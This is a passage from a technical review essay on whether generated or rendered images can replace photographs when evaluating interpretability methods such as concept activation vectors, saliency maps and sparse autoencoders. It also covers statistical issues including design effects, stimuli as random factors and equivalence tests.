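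Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025) had run an earlier and more encouraging comparison in *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*. They used 34 concepts and older generators, and discarded faulty images with the help of a model that compares images with text. Prompts alone gave an average cosine of 0.69 with SD 1.5, 0.69 with SDXL and 0.70 with SDXL-Turbo. Three of their concepts show how these figures compare with the agreement among photographs:

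| Concept | CAVs from different subsets of photographs | Real and generated CAVs (prompts alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | 0.94 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Newspaper | 0.89 | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Taxi sign | 0.93 | 0.46 to 0.67 |

The generators came close to the photographic baseline for honeycombs but fell far short of it for taxi signs. Fine-tuning SD 1.5 on a few photographs of each concept raised its average to 0.78. "Striped" rose from 0.48 to 0.92 and "pen" from 0.32 to 0.93, though "steeple" fell from 0.85 to 0.75. If the fine-tuning photographs were also used to compute the real CAVs, these scores somewhat overstate the improvement.

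The two studies share 32 concepts. On those, SD 1.5 averaged 0.69 in the earlier study and SD 3.5 averaged 0.61 in the later one. The studies also differed in their prompts, filtering and tested models, so the lower average adds little to the evidence that newer generators are worse for this kind of work.

### Scoring a concept's importance

A researcher usually wants to know how much stripes contribute to the answer "zebra", and two rather different CAVs could still agree on that. Astolfi and colleagues mainly used a score that De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, had developed. To compute it for one photograph of a zebra:

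1. Start with every feature map at zero and raise them all to their actual values in small steps, recording how much each position in each map contributes to the zebra output. Keep the positive contributions and rescale them to add up to at most 1. They reach 1 if the zebra output rose more than that of any other class.
2. Weight each feature map by its entry in the CAV. Negative entries become 0 and the largest becomes 1.
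3. Make a *concept map*, which shows how strongly each position matches the CAV, from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply and add:

importance = Σ over positions p of M(p) × Σ over maps i of wᵢ × Aᵢ(p)

Here M is the concept map, w the weights and A the contributions. For example, an image might have two positions and two feature maps. The first map contributes 0.4 on the left and 0.1 on the right, and the second contributes 0.2 and 0.3. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the weighted contributions sum to 0.5 on the left and 0.25 on the right. If the concept map is 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, multiplying each sum by the map's value at that position and adding the results gives an importance of 0.45 + 0.025, or about 0.48.

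De Santis and colleagues tested the importance score on images with a known answer. They trained five networks to tell cucumbers, taxis and zebras apart, with a letter stamped on anywhere from none to all of the training images (C on cucumbers, T on taxis and Z on zebras). Then they tested the networks on images with the wrong letters. If accuracy collapsed, the network must have been relying on the letters. The importance scores followed these results closely. For the network whose training images all had letters, the score for the Z was close to zero, which was correct because the network classified any image without a C or a T as a zebra.

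The older TCAV score did worse in this test, giving high scores to both the objects and the letters, because it counts how often a nudge towards the concept raises the output but ignores by how much. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes how the score can also stay unstable, however many example images the researcher adds, when a concept hardly affects the class. The variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of example images, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* also found. But the effect of the nudge is close to zero for such a concept, so even a tiny remaining error in the CAV can change the sign of the effect.

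The concept "woven", tested on the class "overskirt", may be an example. Its average TCAV score was 0.05 with photographs, 0.63 with Flux, 0.61 with GPT-Image-1 and 0.05 with SD 3.5. The concept's importance on the other score was between 0.003 and 0.008 in all four cases, despite the large differences in TCAV score.

### How large the changes in importance are

Replacing photographs with generated images changed the importance score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.039 for Flux, 0.043 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.041 for SD 3.5, with standard deviations of 0.055, 0.052 and 0.061. These average changes are 55% to 61% of the mean score over all 41 concepts, which was 0.071. Stripes, one of the most important concepts in the study, scored 0.195 for zebras.

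Astolfi and colleagues published scores for each concept, which allow a more detailed comparison. In this table, the scores, drops and cosines are averages over concepts or images, and the correlations compare each generator's 41 concept scores with those from photographs.

| | Photographs | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the real CAV | | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Average importance | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
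| Average size of the change | | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Correlation with scores from photographs | | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Average drop after removing the concept | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Drop as a share of average importance | 44% | 37% | 41% | 41% |

Most of the change is a general drop in scores. With GPT-Image-1, for example, the average score fell by 0.039, almost as much as the average absolute change. The concept map could cause this drop because it sets the top of its scale by how strongly the example images match the CAV. If the generated examples show only perfect stripes, a real zebra on grass will match them less well than they match each other, and its score will drop even though the classifier hasn't changed. Setting the scale with photographs in both cases would show how much of the drop this explains.

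Astolfi and colleagues conclude that generated images fail to replicate the explanatory behaviour of real ones. Besides the changes in the scores, their main evidence is a statistical test showing that scores from the two sources have different distributions. The test clearly establishes a difference, but generally lower scores would be enough to produce one, and many uses of these scores depend only on which concepts score highest. The correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 suggest that generated images preserve much of that information. The study tested at least two concepts for 13 classes. For each generator, the most important concept was the same as with photographs in 10 of those classes, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

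The exceptions are serious, though. With SD 3.5, stripes scored 0.033 for zebras and tattoos 0.040. Those images alone would suggest that stripes matter no more than tattoos for zebras. For the tench, a fish that ImageNet often shows held by an angler, "grandfather" also ranked above "fin" on images from all three generators, while "fin" ranked first on the photographs. The conclusion seems right for the size of the scores and for some individual concepts, but too strong for the overall order.

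The comparison would be firmer with the same baseline as before, which here means splitting the photographs of each concept in half and computing the importance from each half. The difference between the halves would show how much the scores vary when no generator is involved. Some concepts have only 50 photographs, so their halves would be small, but the generated sets could be cut to the same size.

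### Removing the concept from the photographs

A score that measures the importance of stripes should fall when the stripes are removed from photographs of zebras. Astolfi and colleagues had GPT-Image-1 edit the class photographs to remove each concept and keep everything else as similar as possible. The average score fell by 0.031 with CAVs from photographs and by 0.013 to 0.016 with CAVs from generated images. They take this as another sign that generated concepts don't behave like real ones. But the scores with generated images were lower to begin with, and as shares of the average importance score the drops were similar, at 44% for photographs and 37% to 41% for the generators.

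The generative model that removed the concept may also change the lighting or texture of the whole picture, which could make the edited photograph look partly generated. A CAV built from generated images may respond to that look, which would raise its score while the missing stripes lower it.

The researchers checked that the edits had an effect. Where a concept's importance fell more, the classifier's confidence in the class also tended to fall more, with a rank correlation of 0.66. But that doesn't show that the edits removed only the concept. A beer glass without glass, or a golf ball that is no longer round, has lost most of what made it that object. Having GPT-Image-1 remove something irrelevant from the same photographs would be a useful control, because any change in the scores would then come from the editing.

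### Matched scenes from a driving simulator

The CAV comparisons don't match each generated striped surface to a particular photographed one, so they can't separate the effect of how the images look from the effect of what they show. Research on self-driving cars offers a cleaner comparison because some simulators recreate real drives.

Developers test driving software in simulators, but a network could pass such a test for a bad reason. For example, it might turn left because of a pedestrian in the real scene and because of a road sign in the rendered one, and comparing its outputs wouldn't reveal the difference. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) used 2,126 pairs of real and rendered images. The real images come from KITTI, a collection of video recorded from a moving car. The rendered ones come from Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates five of those drives with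 the same camera path, lighting and weather.

Their measure, *decisive feature fidelity*, compares the evidence instead. A rendered image x_s is faithful to its real partner x_r if

D(H(F(x_s)), H(F(x_r))) ≤ ε

F is the network under test, H is an explanation method that maps the image regions responsible for F's output, D is the distance between two maps, and ε is a threshold. H finds the smallest part of the image that changes the output when filled in with plausible content. It repeats the search from several random starts and averages the results. To calculate D, the researchers shrink each map to a 16 × 16 grid and take the mean squared difference between the grids.

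Researchers tested a network that predicts steering angle and the two parts of the YOLOP network that mark drivable area and lane lines. If similar outputs came from similar evidence, the similarity of the outputs for a pair of images should have a strong negative correlation with the distance between their explanation maps. On the pairs held back for testing, the correlation was −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for drivable area and 0.13 for lane lines, and only the steering result was distinguishable from zero.

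Safaei and colleagues also trained a second network to adjust an image generator's settings so that its pictures would better match the real ones in appearance, in the outputs they produced and in the regions that determined those outputs. The outputs became more alike for all three tasks. The distance between the maps fell substantially for steering, by 0.064, but very little for the drivable area (0.025) and lane lines (0.008). For comparison, 90% of the pairs used for calibration had distances below 0.064 for steering, 0.570 for the drivable area and 0.582 for lane lines.

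A trial on one pair gives the clearest example of outputs agreeing for different reasons. Adjusting the generator to match only the drivable-area output cut the output error from 0.017 to 0.004 but increased the distance between the maps from 0.541 to 0.630. Oddly, adjusting it to match only the steering output made that output far worse, so the trial is better as an illustration than as evidence.

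### What matching adds, and what it can't fix

Matching each real image with a rendering of the same scene removes most of the variation between scenes from the comparison. If a score has a standard deviation of 1 on both real and rendered images, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/n with n unmatched images of each kind, and 2(1 − r)/n with n matched pairs whose scores correlate at r. At a correlation of 0.9, matched pairs give the same precision as ten times as many unmatched images. Matching also reveals differences that cancel out in the averages. If a network relies more on the road edge in half the rendered scenes and less in the other half, the averages can be equal even though every pair differs.

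The 2,126 pairs come from five drives, and successive video frames are nearly identical, so the pairs contain much less information than 2,126 separate scenes would. Safaei and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in the matching also inflate the distance.

A larger difficulty is that the measure captures the network's evidence only indirectly, through the explanation method H. Redundant evidence is a problem here, as it was for Hesse and colleagues' birds. If the steering network can follow either edge of the road, the smallest edit that changes its output might be on the left in the photograph and on the right in the rendering, and the maps would differ completely. Conversely, a method that highlights sharp outlines regardless of the network would produce matching maps even if the network used different evidence in the two images.

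Random error in the maps would also weaken the correlation between outputs and evidence, so the low correlations don't by themselves prove that the networks rely on different regions. The distances for YOLOP are a reason to suspect such error. If the maps run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.57 means the two maps together mark at least 57% of the scene, which is a lot for a method that searches for the smallest decisive region. Averaging over random starts reduces the noise, but Safaei and colleagues still list noise among the threats to their results.

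The thresholds come from pairs of real and rendered images. If 90% of these calibration pairs pass by construction, passing is weak evidence that the simulator is good. Safaei and colleagues mention a better option, which is to set the threshold from matched pairs of real images. KITTI could supply rough matches, since two neighbouring frames show almost the same road. If the maps for neighbouring photographs differ as much as the maps for a photograph and its rendered copy, the simulator isn't the main source of the disagreement.

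## Whether methods rank the same on synthetic and real benchmarks

Explanations can change when synthetic images replace photographs, as they did for the driving networks, without affecting which explanation method is better.

### Why an order can survive when the scores don't

The scores in this table are invented. They show three methods on photographs and on two synthetic datasets.

| Method | Photographs | Synthetic dataset 1 | Synthetic dataset 2 |
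|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both synthetic datasets lower the scores by 0.20 on average, but that average doesn't show whether the ranking changes. With the first, every method loses 0.20, so the order stays the same. With the second, A loses 0.30, B loses 0.10 and C loses 0.20, so B overtakes A.

If p is a method's score on photographs and h is its handicap, the amount it loses on synthetic images, then A stays ahead of B when

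p(A) − p(B) > h(A) − h(B)

Handicaps can therefore differ without changing the order, provided the methods' scores on photographs are far enough apart. Two methods with nearly equal scores can swap places because of a tiny difference in handicap. A handicap proportional to the score also preserves the order. If every method loses half its score, the best one loses the most but still comes first.

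Researchers usually can't check this inequality for attribution methods, because they don't have correct explanations for photographs and so don't know p. The closest available test is to keep a known answer and make the rest of the image more realistic.

### Attribution methods and planted rules

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, ran such a test with a benchmark called SMERF. Its basic images are 64 × 64 pixel black squares with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box 10 pixels wide and a small box 4 pixels wide.

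They trained networks to follow seven rules. Under the two simplest, the answer depends only on the large box or only on the letter. A third rule requires both boxes. The other four are conditional. For example, the answer depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

To confirm that a network had learned its rule, they tested it on new images of every combination of objects for which the rule gives an answer. Accuracy was at least 90% for each combination and usually close to 100%. Since the objects appear in nearly all combinations, a network can't easily use one as a clue to another, as it could with Nicolson and colleagues' red triangles.

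An attribution map passes if more than half of its total weight falls on the objects that matter. Kim and colleagues tested 15 methods, counting variants. On the two simplest rules, all but Gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation passed on average. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to pass on every combination under both rules. Even the better methods put less weight on the right object when irrelevant objects were also in the picture.

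All the methods did worse on the five rules that involve several objects. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) only just reached the pass mark on average. Among these rules, only a version of LRP passed on every combination, and only for the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a user couldn't have worked out from its maps which rule the network followed.

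The researchers then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums and repeated the experiments. Scores were generally lower. Methods still did worse on the complicated rules than on the simple ones, but even on the simple rules, every method's worst result was far below the pass mark. Kim and colleagues conclude that SMERF gives a rough, optimistic upper limit on how well a method will do in more complicated real scenes.

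That conclusion concerns only the level of the scores, and the black background may well have affected the order of the methods. Pixel values in these images run from 0 to 1, so a black pixel is 0. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value, which gives the background no weight. Integrated Gradients does the same when it starts from a black image, as it usually does. The plain gradient can give weight to the background and lose points for it. This advantage over the plain gradient mostly disappears on a stadium photograph.

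Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used white silhouettes on black, which would have given the same methods the same advantage. The comparatively good results of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on both benchmarks are therefore less reassuring than they look.

### What a failure or a pass is worth

A method that can't find a white box on a black background will probably also fail to find the evidence in a photograph, but success with the box doesn't reliably predict success with photographs. The version of DeepLIFT that passed on every combination with a black background fell far short on at least one combination with a stadium background.

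Failing an easy synthetic test is stronger evidence about a method than passing one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all methods work well on photographs, and that the test passes 95% of the good methods and 60% of the bad ones. A method that passes then has a 61% chance of being good, only slightly above the initial 50%, while one that fails has an 11% chance.

A failure is a strong warning only because good methods almost always pass. If they passed just 60% of the time, like the bad ones, a failure would leave the chance that a method is good at 50%. Good methods can fail this often when the synthetic images are unlike anything they were designed for.

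Grad-CAM is probably an example. It usually builds its map from the output of the network's last convolutional layer. The networks for SMERF's complicated rules halved the image's width and height four times, leaving a grid of about 4 × 4 cells, each covering 256 pixels. The large box has 100 pixels, so even if Grad-CAM highlighted only the cell containing the box, at most 39% of the map's weight would fall on it, and Grad-CAM would fail. For the small box, the limit is about 6%.

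The networks for the simple rules halved the image only three times, so their cells were a quarter of the size. Part of Grad-CAM's drop on the complicated rules may therefore come from the change of network. A coarse grid matters much less on a photograph in which a husky fills half the frame.

A method can also fail because it measures something other than what the benchmark tests. Under one conditional rule, the correct answer is "no" for an image with the large box and the letter B but no small box. Changing the letter wouldn't change that answer, so the map should highlight only the large box. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored lowest on this combination.

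DeepSHAP approximates the *Shapley value*, which is the average effect of adding an object to the image, taken over every possible order of adding the objects to a blank image. Suppose the network's output is 0.5 for a blank image, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The letter B alone means "yes", so adding it first raises the output by 0.5, while adding it after the box changes nothing, for an average of 0.25. The box lowers the output by 0.5 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, for an average of −0.75. The letter therefore gets a quarter of the weight. If the output for a blank image is 0 instead, the letter gets half, and a perfect Shapley calculation would no longer pass.

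### Sparse autoencoders on collages and photographs

Rankings of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are easier to check, because researchers can compare an SAE's features with human labels of the objects and attributes in photographs. Two recent studies compare several types of SAE, one on collages and the other on labelled photographs. A *TopK* SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each image and sets the rest to zero. A *JumpReLU* SAE learns a threshold for each feature instead. A *vanilla* SAE uses neither method, but its training penalises feature activity.

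Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues compared these three types in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (July 2026). Their collages follow the design of Fel and colleagues, with four small pictures drawn from ten classes such as trucks and birds. Each SAE had ten features, one for each class. They used embeddings from six vision models and tuned the training settings separately for each model.

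One score was the accuracy with which the best single feature detects each class. Averaged over the six models, it was 98.9% for vanilla, 97.5% for TopK and 96.1% for JumpReLU. (A feature that never fires would get 60%.)

The other test used two collages that differed in some of their pictures. The researchers used the SAE's features to swap the differing objects between the two embeddings, which should leave their similarity unchanged. TopK consistently came closest to this, even though vanilla did best in the earlier test on the same kind of collage.

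TopK also had an advantage because the researchers set it to keep exactly four features active, the number of pictures in every collage. The other two types had to learn how many features to use. TopK would lose this advantage on photographs, which don't contain a fixed number of objects. Roberts and colleagues still relied on the swap test when they chose TopK alone for a later experiment, and they used it again to explain similarities between photographs of clothing.

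A month earlier, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) had published an evaluation on photographs, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They criticise collages for lacking visual richness, which may make collages a poor test of larger SAEs. Their photographs came from CUB, a collection of labelled birds, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. They tested TopK, two related methods (BatchTopK and Matryoshka) and JumpReLU, with 128 to 4,096 features.

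For each attribute, a search finds up to three features that together best predict where people marked it. The match score is the F1 of that prediction minus the F1 of an untrained SAE of the same size. The subtraction matters because a larger SAE has more features to choose from, so it will have more matches by chance.

A feature can match a label for the wrong reason. The feature that best matched "sports ball" responded most strongly to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. The researchers therefore also used an image generator, FLUX.2, to edit photographs. They changed one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The features matched to the new attribute should switch on and those matched to the old one should switch off:

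edit score = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed one)

For each pair, the change is 1 if the matched features switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise. When the edit only removes an object, the first term is 0.

Only TopK and JumpReLU appear in both studies, and neither wins consistently:

| Test | Images | TopK against JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each class | Collages | TopK higher with five of six vision models |
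| Swapping objects | Collages | TopK better |
| Match with bird attributes, CLIP embeddings | Photographs | TopK ahead at large sizes, with its peak at 2,048 features |
| Match with bird attributes, DINOv2 embeddings | Photographs | JumpReLU highest of all four types at 4,096 features |
| Response to edited birds, CLIP embeddings | Photographs and generated edits | TopK falls sharply at large sizes, JumpReLU stays fairly steady |

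TopK does better than JumpReLU on the collages. On photographs of birds, TopK does better with one vision model and JumpReLU does better with another. This comparison is rough, because the collage SAEs had ten features and the bird SAEs had hundreds or thousands. Klotz and colleagues also didn't test vanilla SAEs or Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE. Scoring the same trained SAEs on both kinds of image would better show whether the rankings agree.

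The last row of the table also shows a conflict within the June study. With CLIP embeddings of birds, TopK SAEs look better on photographs as they grow to 2,048 features, but their edit score peaks at a smaller size and then drops. Across all the SAEs tested on scenes with CLIP embeddings, the match score and the edit score were almost uncorrelated when the match could use several features, and negatively correlated when it used a single feature.

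The generated images are not the only possible cause of this, because the two scores also measure different things. The match score is high for any feature that tends to be active when the attribute is present. The edit score requires the feature to respond when only that attribute changes, which is a harder test and arguably a better one.

But the edits are imperfect. When the researchers reviewed bird pairs that their automatic check had accepted, they rejected about 10%. Features matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone also switched on or off, on average 12% of the time for scenes and 21% for birds. The researchers consider these rates low, but 21% seems high for an edit that should change a single attribute. Some of the switching may be the features responding to FLUX.2's style.

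### Indirect evidence from rankings of vision models

Several recent studies test whether vision models rank the same on synthetic images as on photographs. They rank models, not interpretability methods, so they can't show which attribution method or SAE to trust. But they have correct answers for both kinds of image, so they can directly measure how much synthetic images handicap each model.

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, ran two such comparisons on drone images. The first tested four models on finding road debris in 76 photographs and in 200 images that a generator made by editing frames of drone video. The second tested four detectors on finding people and vehicles in 1,610 photographs and in 446 images from a different generator. The first task uses F1 and the second uses average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100.

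| Task | Model | Photographs | Generated images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | −0.076 |
| Debris | Qwen3-VL | 0.542 | 0.443 | −0.099 |
| Debris | LocateAnything | 0.518 | 0.395 | −0.124 |
| Debris | Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | −0.205 |
| People and vehicles | Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | +5.92 |
| People and vehicles | RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 | +19.99 |
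| People and vehicles | YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | +12.38 |
| People and vehicles | YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | +12.98 |

On road debris, the models' handicaps differ by a factor of almost three, yet the models rank in the same order on generated images and photographs. The weaker models happened to have the larger handicaps, which widened the gaps. When Zhi and colleagues resampled the images 10,000 times, Gemini came first every time on both kinds of image. They also drew 10,000 random subsets of 76 generated images, to match the number of photographs. Gemini came first in every subset, but the full order matched the one from photographs in only 71.44% of them. Both results are expected from the inequality, since Gemini leads by 0.2 on photographs while the other three models are within 0.075 of each other.

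In the second comparison, Faster R-CNN ranked first on photographs and last on generated images. It led RF-DETR by only 1.32 points on photographs, and switching to generated images raised RF-DETR's score by 14 points more than Faster R-CNN's. Zhi and colleagues didn't resample these results, and the four detectors scored so closely on photographs that a different set of photographs might also reorder them. The photographs and generated images also show different kinds of scene, so the generator may not be the main cause of the change in ranking.

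The difference in object size might matter. Zhi and colleagues compared the 446 generated images with photographs of similar events, such as illegal parking and water rescues. In three of the five groups, about 1% or less of the objects in the generated images were as small as the smallest quarter of those in the photographs. A detector that is unusually good with small objects would therefore gain little advantage on the generated images in those groups. The researchers do not claim that this difference caused the reversal.

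Mushkani (2026), in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, found a more stable ranking with street scenes. Seven models described 50 photographs of Montreal and 50 generated scenes on 30 aspects, including vegetation, seating and overall impression. The models agreed less with local residents on the generated scenes than on the photographs, but ranked in the same order on both. A random ordering of seven models would match a given ranking only once in 5,040 tries, so the match is unlikely to be luck. The lower agreement could come from the residents as well as the models, since people may find generated scenes harder to judge consistently.

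A third study, *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), introduced Common-O, a benchmark in which models look at two pictures and name the objects that appear in both. Some pairs are photographs the researchers took themselves, and others are rendered images. The rendered pairs were generally harder, but the gap was smaller for models that did badly overall. That is partly unavoidable, because the score of a model that is right about 1% of the time can barely fall. The added difficulty needn't change the models' ranking, although it can make strong and weak models look more alike than they are.

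Part of the difficulty came from the researchers' choice to use backgrounds such as green marble and to change the relative sizes of objects, so that a rubber duck could be as big as a remote control. Ross and colleagues suggest that such scenes were rare in the models' training data. Rendering the same objects at their normal sizes on ordinary tables would show how much of the gap comes from the rendering itself.

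## How to tell a property of the classes from a property of the generator

With one generator, one prompt and one tested model, a researcher can't tell why the wolves in the twelve-animal example were close to the huskies. A real resemblance, the model's reliance on grey fur or a flaw in the generated images would produce the same result.

### A study that could answer the question

A look that affects all the generated animals equally doesn't change the distances between their centroids, so a suitable measure is

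r = d²(husky, wolf) / (average of d²(husky, other dog-like animal))

where d is the distance between two centroids. If r is well below 1, huskies lie closer to wolves than to coyotes, foxes or German shepherds. Including trout in the average would lower r for a reason that nobody doubts.

For each animal, the researcher collects 50 photographs from each of two unrelated sources and has a language model caption all 100. Five generators then make two images from every caption, using a new seed each time, for a total of 1,000 generated images per animal. These images should roughly match the photographs in pose, age and setting. A second generated set puts all twelve animals in the same 100 scenes. The researcher then uses all the images to test several models that were trained in different ways and share no component, such as a text encoder, with the generators.

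| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Generated images and the photographs they match | Generators make huskies and wolves too alike |
| One generator and another | One generator has an unusual idea of a husky |
| Animals in their usual settings and all animals in the same scenes | The backgrounds bring the two animals together |
| One prompt and another | The result depends on the wording |
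| One tested model and another | Only one model places the animals close together |
| One photographic source and the other | The result depends on who collected the photographs |

All the tested models could rely on grey fur, so agreement between them doesn't settle that point. The researcher can recolour the photographed huskies brown and check whether r rises.

Someone with good photographs of both animals could answer the original question without a generator. Generated images are still useful for showing every animal in the same scenes and for checking the generators.

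*GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) is a dataset with much of this structure, though it was built to test detectors of generated images. It has ten classes, such as dogs and trucks, with 1,000 prompts for each class. FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512 each generated two images from every prompt, and every image had its own seed. Because the prompts were identical, a difference between two generators' images can't come from the wording, but it can come from how a generator interprets a word. For example, HunyuanImage generated bulls instead of bullfrogs.

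### Why 1,000 images can count as 16

Images from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so each new one adds less information than an image from a new prompt. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of images per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between images from the same prompt or, equivalently, the share of the total variance between prompts. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative. With 1,000 images from 5 prompts and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, so the set is as informative as about 16 independent images.

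| Prompts | Images per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 200 | 60.7 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 | 149 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.3 | 769 |

More seeds hardly help. Even a million images from the same 5 prompts would give less information than 17 independent images, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of prompts divided by the correlation between images from the same prompt (5/0.3). A researcher who treats the 1,000 images as independent will report a standard error almost eight times too small (the square root of the design effect, 60.7).

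The value of 0.3 is only an example, since the real correlation depends on the generator and on what the researcher measures. Five prompts are too few to estimate it well, and it can't be estimated from a single prompt. Astolfi and colleagues used one prompt per concept, so if ρ were 0.3, the 200 images from each generator would provide about as much information as 3 independent images for a conclusion about prompts in general.

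Using too few prompts also biases r. Random error in each centroid adds about V/n to a squared distance, where V is the variance of the class and n is the equivalent number of independent images. Suppose the true squared distances are 0.2 to the wolf and 0.5 to the other animals, so r is 0.4. If V is 0.8, n is 16 and each animal has its own prompts, both distances grow by 0.1 and r rises to 0.5. To avoid this, the researcher can split the prompts in half, compute centroids h₁ and w₁ for huskies and wolves from one half and h₂ and w₂ from the other, and use (h₁ − w₁)·(h₂ − w₂) as the squared distance. The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they cancel on average.

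Khan and colleagues' 2,000 images per class and generator would provide about as much information as 1,540 independent images at the same correlation. The true figure is probably lower, because they assembled the prompts from short lists of attributes such as subtype, scene and camera angle. All the prompts also end with the same instructions about realism, so we can't tell from this dataset how the images would differ without them.

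### Prompts and generators as samples

The design effect matters only if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about prompts beyond the 5 in the study, as most researchers do. Psychologists have argued about the same issue for decades. In the 1960s the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman pointed out that many studies of language would have little scientific point if their conclusions applied only to the words used. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) quote Coleman in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* and extend the argument to brain scans.

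Statisticians call a factor *random* if the items in the study are a sample from a larger set that would have served just as well, even if the researcher chose them carefully. Psychologists routinely treat the people in a study as a random factor, but *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) notes that they seldom do the same for the pictures those people look at.

Westfall and colleagues showed that treating the stimuli as a sample can greatly weaken a result. They reanalysed scans of 111 people looking at 20 angry or fearful faces and 3 simple shapes. In the standard analysis, which treats only the people as a sample, the amygdala responded more to faces than to shapes, and the difference was 26 times its uncertainty. When they treated the pictures as a sample too, that ratio fell to 2.8. For the comparison between angry and fearful faces, the ratio fell from 3.3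 to 0.7, which is no evidence of a difference.

The drop was larger when there were fewer stimuli. In another task, nearly everyone heard the same 6 stories, and the average effect across the brain fell from 4.83 to 2.67. The arithmetic problems in that task came from a pool of more than 7,000, and their average effect fell only from 8.47 to 8.12. In simulations with no real difference between conditions, the standard analysis found a difference up to 65% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Testing more people can't fix this, just as generating images from more seeds can't make up for having too few prompts.

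*The generalizability crisis* applies the argument to tasks and research sites as well. The same reasoning covers generators. If g generators each make k images from the same p prompts, then

variance of the average = G/g + P/p + I/(gp) + E/(gpk)

G is the variance between generators, P the variance between prompts, I the variance from prompts affecting generators differently, and E the variance between seeds. If these make up 10%, 18%, 9% and 63% of the total, the correlation between images from the same prompt within one generator is 0.3. Then 1,000 images from one generator and 5 prompts give about as much precision as 6 independent images, each with its own generator and prompt. The proposed study, with five generators, 100 prompts and two seeds, also has 1,000 images per animal, but gives about as much precision as 44 independent images. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from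 having only five generators.

Five generators give only a poor estimate of the variance between generators, so a 95% interval has to extend about 2.8 standard errors each way instead of the usual 2. Generators also aren't independent draws, since many were trained on similar web images. The researcher could instead limit the claim to the five generators and keep a sixth aside to test it.

Khan and colleagues held out Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in this way. They trained 17 networks to distinguish photographs from images made by the other three generators. The networks were 97% to 99.9% accurate on new images from those generators, but only 79% to 96% accurate on images from the fourth, mostly because they mistook generated images for photographs. They still tended to rate the fourth generator's images as more synthetic than photographs, with AUCs above 0.98. The four generators therefore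 seem to share some trace that photographs lack, though part of it may come from shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels. If generators share visible traces, they may also share errors in how they depict huskies, so agreement among five generators would not rule out a shared error.

### How to show that two results agree

Suppose r is 0.60 on photographs and 0.55 on generated images, and the difference of −0.05 has a standard error of 0.06. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the two kinds of image agree, because a study with very few prompts would rarely find a significant difference even if the generated images were badly wrong. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found this kind of mistake in almost all of the 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect".

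An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. Before looking at the results, the researcher chooses a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. Two one-sided tests then ask whether the data rule out a difference as low as −Δ and one as high as Δ:

t₁ = (difference + Δ) / standard error

t₂ = (difference − Δ) / standard error

With large samples and the usual 5% error rate, the results are equivalent if t₁ is above 1.645 and t₂ is below −1.645. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ.

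With Δ = 0.1, t₁ is only 0.83 in the example. The interval runs from −0.149 to 0.049, so the study shows neither a difference nor agreement. If more prompts and generators cut the standard error to 0.02, the interval would run from −0.083 to −0.017. The results would then differ significantly and still be equivalent, because the difference would be real but too small to matter.

A very small p-value can make a negligible difference look important. Astolfi and colleagues' test of importance scores gave a p-value below one in a million, but they set no margin for what counts as negligible, so the test can't show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

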